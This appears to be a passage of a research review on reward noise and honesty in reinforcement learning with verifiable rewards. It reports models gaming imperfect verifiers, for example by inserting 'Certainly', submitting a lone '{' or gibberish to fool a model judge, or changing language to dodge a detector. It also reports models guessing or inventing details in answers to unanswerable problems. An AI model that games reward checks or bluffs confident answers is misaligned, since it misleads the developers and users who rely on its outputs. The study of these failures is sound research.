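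Model judges accept wrong answers more often than rule-based matchers do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rule-based matcher rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the model judge rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. With the judge's rates, the formula gives a 79 percent chance that a passing answer is correct at c = 0.6 and a 12 percent chance at c = 0.05.

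Judges can also accept outputs that contain no answer. In work that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Llama-3-70B marked single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" as correct 80.6 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6 percent of the time. Larger judges did not reliably make fewer of these errors.

Premise 1 therefore holds best for short mathematical answers scored by a rule-based matcher against a correct key. It is weaker for code, where the tests cover only some possible inputs, and often weakest where a model judges the answers.

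### Why errors that recur do more harm

The harm false positives do in training depends on more than the size of f. Suppose f = 0.10 because the verifier has a 10 percent chance of accepting any wrong output, regardless of its content. Correct outputs receive an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.10. Training still favours correct outputs, but the model learns more slowly because the gap in average reward is 0.85 instead of 1.

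*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this idea mathematically. If J = t − f is positive, correct answers gradually take over, and noise mainly changes how long that takes. If J is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong answers, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

Now suppose f = 0.10 because a tenth of the wrong outputs contain a particular word, and the verifier accepts anything that contains it. Those outputs always get a reward of 1, while correct outputs average 0.95. Training therefore makes the word more common, and f rises. If f reached 1 while c stayed at 0.05, only about 5 percent of passes would be correct. Recurring false negatives are usually less harmful, because a model can learn to avoid the format the verifier rejects and still answer correctly.

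Experiments mostly support this, though tolerance for random noise varies. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 percent of the rewards, even though J was still positive. Random noise can also lower the final score if the developer stops training after a fixed number of steps.

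Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and recurring verifier errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose correct answers they could always compute, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. With a clean verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 percent. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but barely changed the final accuracy. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English only caused a delay, because one model switched to Chinese and the other padded its answers with repeated words until the language detector misclassified them.

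Recurring false positives lowered the model's final accuracy in experiments by Gupta and Joshi. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound and stopped improving too early. Accuracy ended at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for training without verifier errors. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, because the model learned to write Python-like code, which it could not run, and then make up a result.

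The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Outputs that began with "Certainly" tended to be right anyway, while outputs with code tended to be wrong. The overall error rate did not predict the damage. In another test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side. Accepting answers on only one side made the verifier stricter but led to worse training, presumably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

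Egashira and colleagues chose their errors, so their results show what recurring false positives can do, but not the usual effect of real ones. Zhang tested real ones by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model twice for 400 steps, once with MBPP's original tests as the reward and once with the extra tests. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. But on tasks held back from training, the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart, and Zhang calculated a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the true gap.

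Some wrong programs did earn reward. In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one passing sample, every passing sample was a false positive, so the update reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests. But the share of false positives did not grow, even in a run twice as long. The untrained model already made most of the same mistakes, and no single wrong program became dominant. A likely reason is that these bugs were specific to particular tasks. Unlike "Certainly", which a model can put in any answer, a mistake about one function doesn't help it pass the tests for another.

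Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the 58 studies that how much an error harms training depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. They also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. Zhang's result comes from models of about one billion parameters and short tasks, so it gives little reassurance about large models on long tasks, where there are more ways to pass without solving the task. Some of those ways involve tampering with the tests, which is discussed under premise 4.

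### Scores that rise without a correct reward

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that a model's math accuracy can rise even when the reward carries no information about correctness. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding the model for matching wrong answers also brought it close to the result of training with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

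Shao and colleagues suggested that the rewards brought out a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps it. GRPO's clipping rule treats likely and unlikely tokens differently, so even random rewards can push a model further towards what it already tends to write.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8 percent. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The paper also suggests that an unfamiliar test format lowered the model's starting score, so some of the improvement may just be adjustment to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of Qwen models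 and argues that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers.

Contamination may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains on models outside the Qwen family too. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful signal, and that random rewards mainly affect how varied a model's outputs are, which helps if the model is already strong. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards. When the prompt included an instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 percent in 500 steps. Because the prompts contained no actual problem and the rewards carried no information, the training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

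A simpler reply to the result with wrong answers is that many of them were right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 8 were correct. The original key had listed only one of several valid answers, or the matcher had missed an equivalent form. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4 percent of the data and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

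Those wrong answers came from the model itself, so they resembled mistakes it was already inclined to make. The model received far more reward when graded against them than against the correct answers. Training it with random numbers as the answers, which it had no tendency to produce, left it worse than before training. Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, and had to correct 62 percent of the answers. Five models were 5 to 12 percent less accurate when trained on the original answers than when trained on the corrected ones.

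A higher score after RLVR can therefore mean that a model follows the facts better, but it can also come from remembered answers, a more convenient format or better use of an ability the model already had. Researchers also often give the trained model more attempts per question than the baseline, according to Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. When they matched the number of attempts, the prompts and the dataset versions, several well-known gains shrank substantially or disappeared. They still consider RLVR effective on tasks that a program can check.

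The fact test separates some of these explanations, because a model that has memorised the answer to a MATH-500 problem will keep giving it after an experimenter alters the problem. A gain on problems written after the model's training data ends is also good evidence, since memory can't explain it. Neither test shows that the reward created the ability, but this may not matter for tracking the truth. If training makes a model use a sound method that it could already use but often didn't, its answers will follow the facts more often.

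### Better checks and their limits

Adding tests can correct weak test suites, but it can also introduce new errors. In Zhang's experiment, the extra tests removed the inflated reward but barely improved the model. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing just the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the rewarded false positives. When Rajan had a language model write tests to repair faulty tasks, 61.9 percent of the tests were defective and rejected the reference patch, replacing false positives with false negatives.

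Formal proofs rule out invalid steps, but someone still has to translate the problem correctly. An audit of five benchmarks for Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle, recorded 4,833 findings. Some formal statements were vacuous, so proving them established nothing about the intended problem, and others could not be proved. One automated system translates a model's answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. Of the answers it accepts, 84.5 percent are correct, well below the precision Huang and colleagues measured for rule-based matchers. Most questions outside mathematics have no formal statement to prove.

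Stronger judges help if developers use them sparingly. Huang and colleagues consulted a model judge only when a rule-based matcher had rejected an answer. More than 98 percent of accepted answers were still correct, and the trained model's average benchmark score was 57.3 percent instead of 55.0. Training took about a quarter longer. They then fine-tuned the judge, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to fool. After about 450 training steps, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the trained model's answers fell, because the trained model had begun to submit a single "{" or long strings of gibberish. A different judge, which gave verdicts without first writing out its reasoning, did not have this problem.

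Developers can also use a trusted verifier some of the time. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step prevented most of the damage from words like "Certainly". With "python", they needed it on every second step. Mathematical corrections for noise, such as those Cai and colleagues propose, depend on estimates of how often the verifier errs. When Zhu and Kang tried such a correction on wrong answers from the model itself, it didn't help, even when they gave it the true error rate.

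A verifier's error rates can also change as the models it checks improve. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge working without an answer key rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17 percent of those from stronger ones, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. On a task with c = 0.05 and t = 0.95, that rise would lower the share of passing answers that are correct from 14 to 6 percent, close to the 5 percent expected with no check.

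## Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

A verifier that never makes a mistake would make premise 1 true, but premise 2, that admitting ignorance earns more reward than guessing, could still be false. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer earns p on average, which is more than abstaining earns whenever p is above zero.

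*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that abstaining never has the highest expected score under a binary grader, which gives every response either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. This holds whatever the test-taker believes about which answers are correct, because at least one answer has some chance of earning 1 and an abstention has none. Searching the web or reasoning for longer doesn't change the result, because a guess still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

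OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A guess of "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would earn about 10 points and state about 3,640 false birthdays, while a model that always admits ignorance would earn no points and state none.

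Kalai and colleagues wrote about grading in general, and mostly about benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining. A benchmark influences a model indirectly, when developers keep the data and methods that raise the model's score. In RLVR the scoring rule is the training objective, so training gives the model a direct incentive to guess.

Accuracy can reveal little about how much a model guesses. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 52 percent. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better by two points, although it made almost three times as many errors.

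Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining produces plausible errors before a model receives any reward. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't seen. In a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead of guessing, but a right-or-wrong reward doesn't favor abstaining.

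### The incentive in one GRPO group

Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times during GRPO training. One response is correct, four are wrong, and three are "I don't know". The correct response gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the mean reward is 0.125.

| Response | Number | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | +0.875 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 0 | −0.125 |
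| "I don't know" | 3 | 0 | −0.125 |

The five answers average (0.875 − 4 × 0.125) / 5 = +0.075, and the abstentions average −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.33, gives average advantages of +0.23 and −0.38. The update therefore moves probability from abstaining to answering, even though four of the five answers were wrong.

The update makes each wrong answer less likely, but it does the same to each abstention. Because every token in a response gets the same advantage, anything the five answers have in common becomes more likely on balance. They might share a habit of settling on a number instead of stopping to say that the problem can't be solved.

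The average reward for answering exceeds the reward for abstaining by the share of answers that are correct, which here is one in five. If no answer is correct, all eight responses earn zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A right-or-wrong reward therefore makes abstaining less likely on questions the model sometimes gets right, has no direct effect on questions it never gets right, and never makes abstaining more likely in any group.

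Some of this drop in abstention is useful, since a model should learn to try problems it could solve. But if the model also stops abstaining on impossible questions, it must have learned to answer on questions that had answers and then applied that habit to ones that don't.

### Maths problems with a piece missing

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether the habit carries over. They trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. They used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, but the incentive comes from the reward, so it is the same under both. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

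OpenAI's o3-mini created the unanswerable problems by altering solvable ones, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, then erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, because the numbers must run from 1 to 69. The altered version omits the starting number, so 37 also fits if the numbers run from 27 to 44. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model that had also trained on unanswerable problems worked out that the starting number and the length of the list were both unknown, and replied "I don't know".

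Altering a problem in this way is a form of the fact test. The prompt no longer determines an answer, so a model that tracks the truth should stop giving one. Shi and colleagues ran the test on 246 altered problems that people had verified and 600 unanswerable word problems from the UMWP dataset. They also used 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from the SelfAware dataset, such as where all aliens are located.

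Training lowered the refusal rate of every model on all three sets. The rates were already low before training, averaging between 0 and 20 percent across the three sets. On the unanswerable maths problems in UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30 percent of the time before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other three models abstained on at most 1 percent of these problems after training.

The scoring rule may not be the only cause. All of the training problems had answers, so the models may have learned to treat every problem as answerable. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the incentive to guess, and ordinary RLVR usually involves both.

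Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones. Answering "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on these problems, and any other answer earned 0. Abstaining on a solvable problem still earned 0. The table shows the results, in percent, for each model after ordinary training and after training on the mixture.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
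|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusal rate on unanswerable questions* | | | | |
| UMWP | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| SelfAware | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| Altered competition problems | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| *Accuracy on solvable problems* | | | | |
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
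| Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC23 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

The three larger models learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions. The smallest model barely changed on maths, and its average refusal rate reached about 90 percent only with a mixture containing 30 percent unanswerable problems.

Accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons, usually by five points or less. The largest losses were on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where one model lost 10 points. Ten points is only four problems, but Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs, and all four models lost accuracy on this set. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. When half were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy fell from about 36 to 25 percent.

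One possible reason for the loss is that a model can't always tell whether a problem is unanswerable or just hard. If it has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem and the problem has a 10 percent chance of being unanswerable, abstaining has twice the expected reward of trying. The training data also contained errors. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that about 13 percent did not meet their standard for an unanswerable problem. If some of those were still solvable, the reward sometimes favoured abstaining when an answer existed.

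The remedy rewards a model for recognising that a problem has no answer, but not for admitting that it can't solve a problem that has one. A model that can't solve a problem but is sure it has an answer therefore still gains by guessing.

Shi and colleagues took the improvement on SelfAware as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the SelfAware questions they used were unanswerable, and all five accuracy tests were in mathematics. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100 percent on SelfAware, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99. To rule out the possibility that the models were refusing factual questions indiscriminately, they would have needed to test them on ordinary factual questions as well.

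*Abstain-R1* (2026) discourages blanket refusal by penalising abstention on solvable problems. On unanswerable ones, a model gets some credit for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing. Other researchers give abstentions and errors different scores, as Goldberg proposed. But *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that a small model kept answering almost every question when the penalty for errors was below a certain threshold.

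### Abstention in reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user says a vet prescribed their dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

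Two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from, and they also abstained less in mathematics and science. This result is relevant to reasoning models in general but provides little evidence about RLVR, because both models had learned to reason by imitating worked examples. They may have learned from those examples to abstain less.

The better evidence comes from Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues released the model as it stood after each stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could compare it just before and just after RLVR. Abstention had mostly improved during fine-tuning and preference training, and RLVR then made it worse. The larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 gave consistent results.

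Fine-tuning before RLVR also did harm. It sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions. The abstention scores are imperfect, since a language model classified the responses and matched human labels on 88 percent of a sample.

Reasoning for longer didn't reliably improve abstention either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it became more accurate on solvable problems, but its abstention rate did not improve on unanswerable versions of GSM8K problems and got worse on UMWP. The researchers got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

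Developers can train a model to reason without making it answer every question. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggests that the o1 models may use their reasoning to recognise when they don't know an answer. Another reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, also has a high abstention rate. OpenAI has not published the full training rewards for these models, so their abstentions don't show that a right-or-wrong reward is harmless.

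### Whether the model still knows

One reply to these results is that training changes a model's answers without destroying its ability to recognise a bad question. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both reasoning models and ordinary ones abstain more. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the two instruction-tuned models often learned to abstain within 50 training steps, which suggests they didn't have to learn from scratch how to spot a flawed problem.

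In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether five reasoning models would abstain on competition problems altered to be unanswerable. The models abstained on only 17 to 54 percent of them. In some of the failures, the model made up an answer. In others, it kept reconsidering the problem until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and asked for an answer, the model could correctly abstain in more than half of the cases where it had reached the limit, and in some of the cases where it had gone on to make up an answer.

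Liu and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, most probes could distinguish answerable problems from unanswerable ones with more than 80 percent accuracy. But a probe might detect a side effect of how o3-mini had rewritten the problems, so this result alone doesn't show that the models recognised the flaw. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable. The explanations were often correct, but the request itself revealed that the problem was flawed.

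Liu and colleagues' strongest evidence is that they could make the models abstain more without retraining them. When a model's internal state showed signs that it had recognised an unanswerable problem, they intervened in its reasoning. One model's refusal rate rose from 17 to 61 percent, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only about one point. The models must therefore have had some usable ability to recognise unanswerable problems. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare models before and after RLVR, so they can't tell whether that training had weakened this ability.

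If this reply is correct, the problem may be fairly easy to fix, but it is also a problem of honesty. A model that represents a question as unanswerable and gives a number anyway is bluffing, which means making a claim to get the reward while representing the claim as false or having no grounds for it. A model that failed to detect the missing condition would be mistaken but not dishonest.

### Whether a guess on a test is dishonest

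Another reply is that guessing on a test isn't lying. Students guess when a blank earns nothing, and examiners know that an answer may be a guess. Likewise, a model that guesses only when the instructions invite it to isn't misleading anyone. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that people guess more on exams than in everyday life. They propose that every test question should state how it scores errors and abstentions, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When the scoring was stated, GPT-5-mini, which had often abstained on SimpleQA, became more accurate than o4-mini.

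This defence doesn't fit the maths experiments very well. Shi and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Liu and colleagues also told them not to introduce any assumptions, and the models still did. Even an examiner who expects guesses wouldn't expect a student to invent part of the question. One problem asked how much a customer would save by buying an appliance through a television advertisement. The model added a $9.99 shipping charge that the problem never mentioned and gave a final answer of 6.

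The dog's owner could act on the answer and isn't setting a test. A model can learn to guess on exams but admit ignorance to the owner only if its training treats the two situations differently, and a reward that gives zero for every abstention doesn't do that.

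## Rewards that pay for admitted ignorance and stated confidence

To rescue premise 2, Goldberg scored abstention below a right answer and above a wrong one. Whether that makes a model admit ignorance depends on the exact scores.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L. A model whose best answer has probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L from giving it. This is more than zero only if

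p > L / (1 + L).

This is a form of Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow, who worked out when a character-reading machine should reject a character instead of guessing. If L = 1, the threshold is 1/2, so a model that is 60 percent likely to be right gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average by answering. If L = 3, the threshold is 3/4, and the same model loses 0.6 on average by answering. The usual RLVR reward has L = 0, so the threshold is zero. A developer who wants a threshold of t can set L to t/(1 − t). If abstaining earns a reward of a instead of 0, the threshold becomes (L + a)/(1 + L).

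In the earlier GRPO example, one of eight responses was correct, four were wrong and three were abstentions. With L = 1, the mean reward is −0.375. Subtracting it leaves +1.375 for the correct answer, −0.625 for each wrong one and +0.375 for each abstention. The one correct and four wrong answers average −0.225, compared with +0.075 under the right-or-wrong reward, so the update moves probability towards abstaining, which is the right direction when only one answer in five is correct.

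But if none of the eight responses is an abstention, L makes no difference, because after GRPO's scaling, rewards of 1 and −3 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

### Three-valued rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the reward with L = 1. It used GRPO to train two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. The table shows the larger model's results, in percent, on CRAG's test questions when it also received retrieved documents.

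| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Imitating, with "I don't know" as the answer to questions beyond the model | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| Reward of +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward of +1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

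The last two rows differ only in the score for abstaining. Raising it from −1 to 0 halved the errors and lowered correct answers by 3.7 points. Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, correct answers fell further, from 52.2 to 44.4 percent, while errors fell from 47.7 to 18.8 percent. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, correct answers fell from 26.1 to 15.0 percent, so the model was abstaining on many questions it could have got right.

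It had learned to refuse selectively. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, where every problem has an answer, it abstained only 2.7 percent of the time and answered slightly more problems correctly than before training. The model in the third row, which had learned to abstain by imitation, refused 91.3 percent of the same GSM8K problems. Together, the CRAG and GSM8K results are better evidence that a model recognises what it doesn't know than results on unanswerable questions alone.

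Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which put the threshold for answering at 25 and 75 percent. The model abstained on 15.4 percent of questions with the first and 33.7 percent with the second. They concluded that a reward of 0 was best, but their measure was the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains the model to maximise. If the measure also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would come out ahead, by 51.6 to 49.2. Someone has to decide how bad an error is before an experiment can find the best reward for abstaining.

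### The same reward in different models

Chow's rule compares the threshold with a model's chance of being right, so the same scores can affect a weak model and a strong one very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with L = 1 and various rewards for abstaining. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite (2 billion parameters) answered 47 percent correctly and Qwen3 (4 billion) 68 percent. The table shows the percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining responses after training, alongside the threshold from the formula above.

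| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The results follow the rule fairly closely. A blind guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so a reward of −0.5 for abstaining is never higher than the expected reward for guessing, and neither model abstained at that setting. Granite switched from mostly answering to mostly abstaining as the threshold passed its average accuracy. We would expect this from a model that can only roughly distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, because its estimated chance of being right would be similar on all of them.

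With an abstention reward of +0.3, Granite abstained on every question. With a reward of 0, it had answered 21 percent of the questions, and about 71 percent of those answers were correct. That is above the 65 percent threshold, so it would have received a slightly higher reward by continuing to answer them. But when all eight responses to a question are abstentions, GRPO gets no training signal from that question, so a model that starts abstaining too often can get stuck doing so. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

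The opposite failure occurred on open-ended maths problems. Granite almost never said "I don't know" there before training, so the abstention reward had almost nothing to reinforce. It finished with 66 percent correct, 34 percent wrong and no abstentions. Jha and colleagues then did what Goldberg had suggested and taught the phrase by example first, replacing a random 30 percent of the answers in the examples with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, the examples gave the model no indication of when to abstain. After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39 percent of the problems, got 35 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. Compared with the version that never abstained, its share of correct answers fell by 31 percentage points, while its share of wrong answers fell by only 8.

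Labelling the questions a model can't answer doesn't fully solve this. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as beyond the model if all of them were wrong. They then rewarded abstention as much as a correct answer, but only on the marked questions. This didn't improve on the plain three-valued reward. They suggest the labels went out of date as the model learned.

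### Rewarding the absence of errors

A different approach is to reward any response that contains no false statement. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* with what they called a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training prompt. During training, a program retrieved the passages most relevant to the model's response, and a second language model checked whether the response contradicted them. The response earned a reward of 1 if the second model found no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

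They trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on prompts that people had sent to chatbots. In biographies written by the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of false claims fell from 76.2 to 45.8 percent. Across biographies and a second test of long answers, the average share fell from 61.9 to 37.5 percent. On two tests with short answers, the average share of wrong answers fell from 60.6 to 27.6 percent.

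Most of the improvement on short answers came from abstaining. On PopQA, which asks about facts of varying obscurity, the trained model abstained on 55.2 percent of questions. It got 40.2 percent of the rest right, up from 22.3 percent. When the researchers told it to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6 percent, almost the same as before training, so it hadn't lost the facts.

By Chow's rule, this reward alone would produce a model that never answers, because "I don't know" contradicts no web page and so always earns 1, while an answer earns only p on average. The penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. Correct answers and abstentions have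 the same r, so the ratio between them stays the same, and only wrong answers become rarer. If the original model is right 20 percent of the time on some question, wrong 70 percent and abstains 10 percent, the ideal result is close to two correct answers for every abstention.

The outcome therefore depends on the original model and on β. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model earned its reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the web pages supported. That also lowered hallucination, but the model padded its answers with irrelevant truths or wrote in generalities. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, whereas the model trained with the binary reward scored 53.9.

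The check also fails to penalize false statements that the retrieved passages don't address, because those statements don't contradict the passages.

### Stating a confidence

All these rewards make the model choose between answering and abstaining at a threshold the developer sets in advance. Alternatively, the model can always answer and state its confidence, q, and the reward can depend on both the answer and the confidence. A scoring rule for confidence is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, (q − a)², where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

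| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

In general, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, so the model does best with q = p. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between q and a, the model would do best by claiming 100 percent confidence whenever p was above one half.

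Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. The term p(1 − p) is zero when p is zero, so a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding the usual reward for correctness:

R = a − (q − a)².

When the stated confidence q equals the true chance p that the answer is right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 70 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 40 percent chance has 0.16, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

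They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions that require combining information from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 percent. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

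A calibrated model's confidence may do little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, as with the patch reviewer that was always 90 percent confident. A model that answered 62 percent of these questions correctly and always stated 62 percent confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.24. The trained model scored 0.21, only a little better. Still, its stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 69 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The ordinary model's figure was 50 percent, no better than chance.

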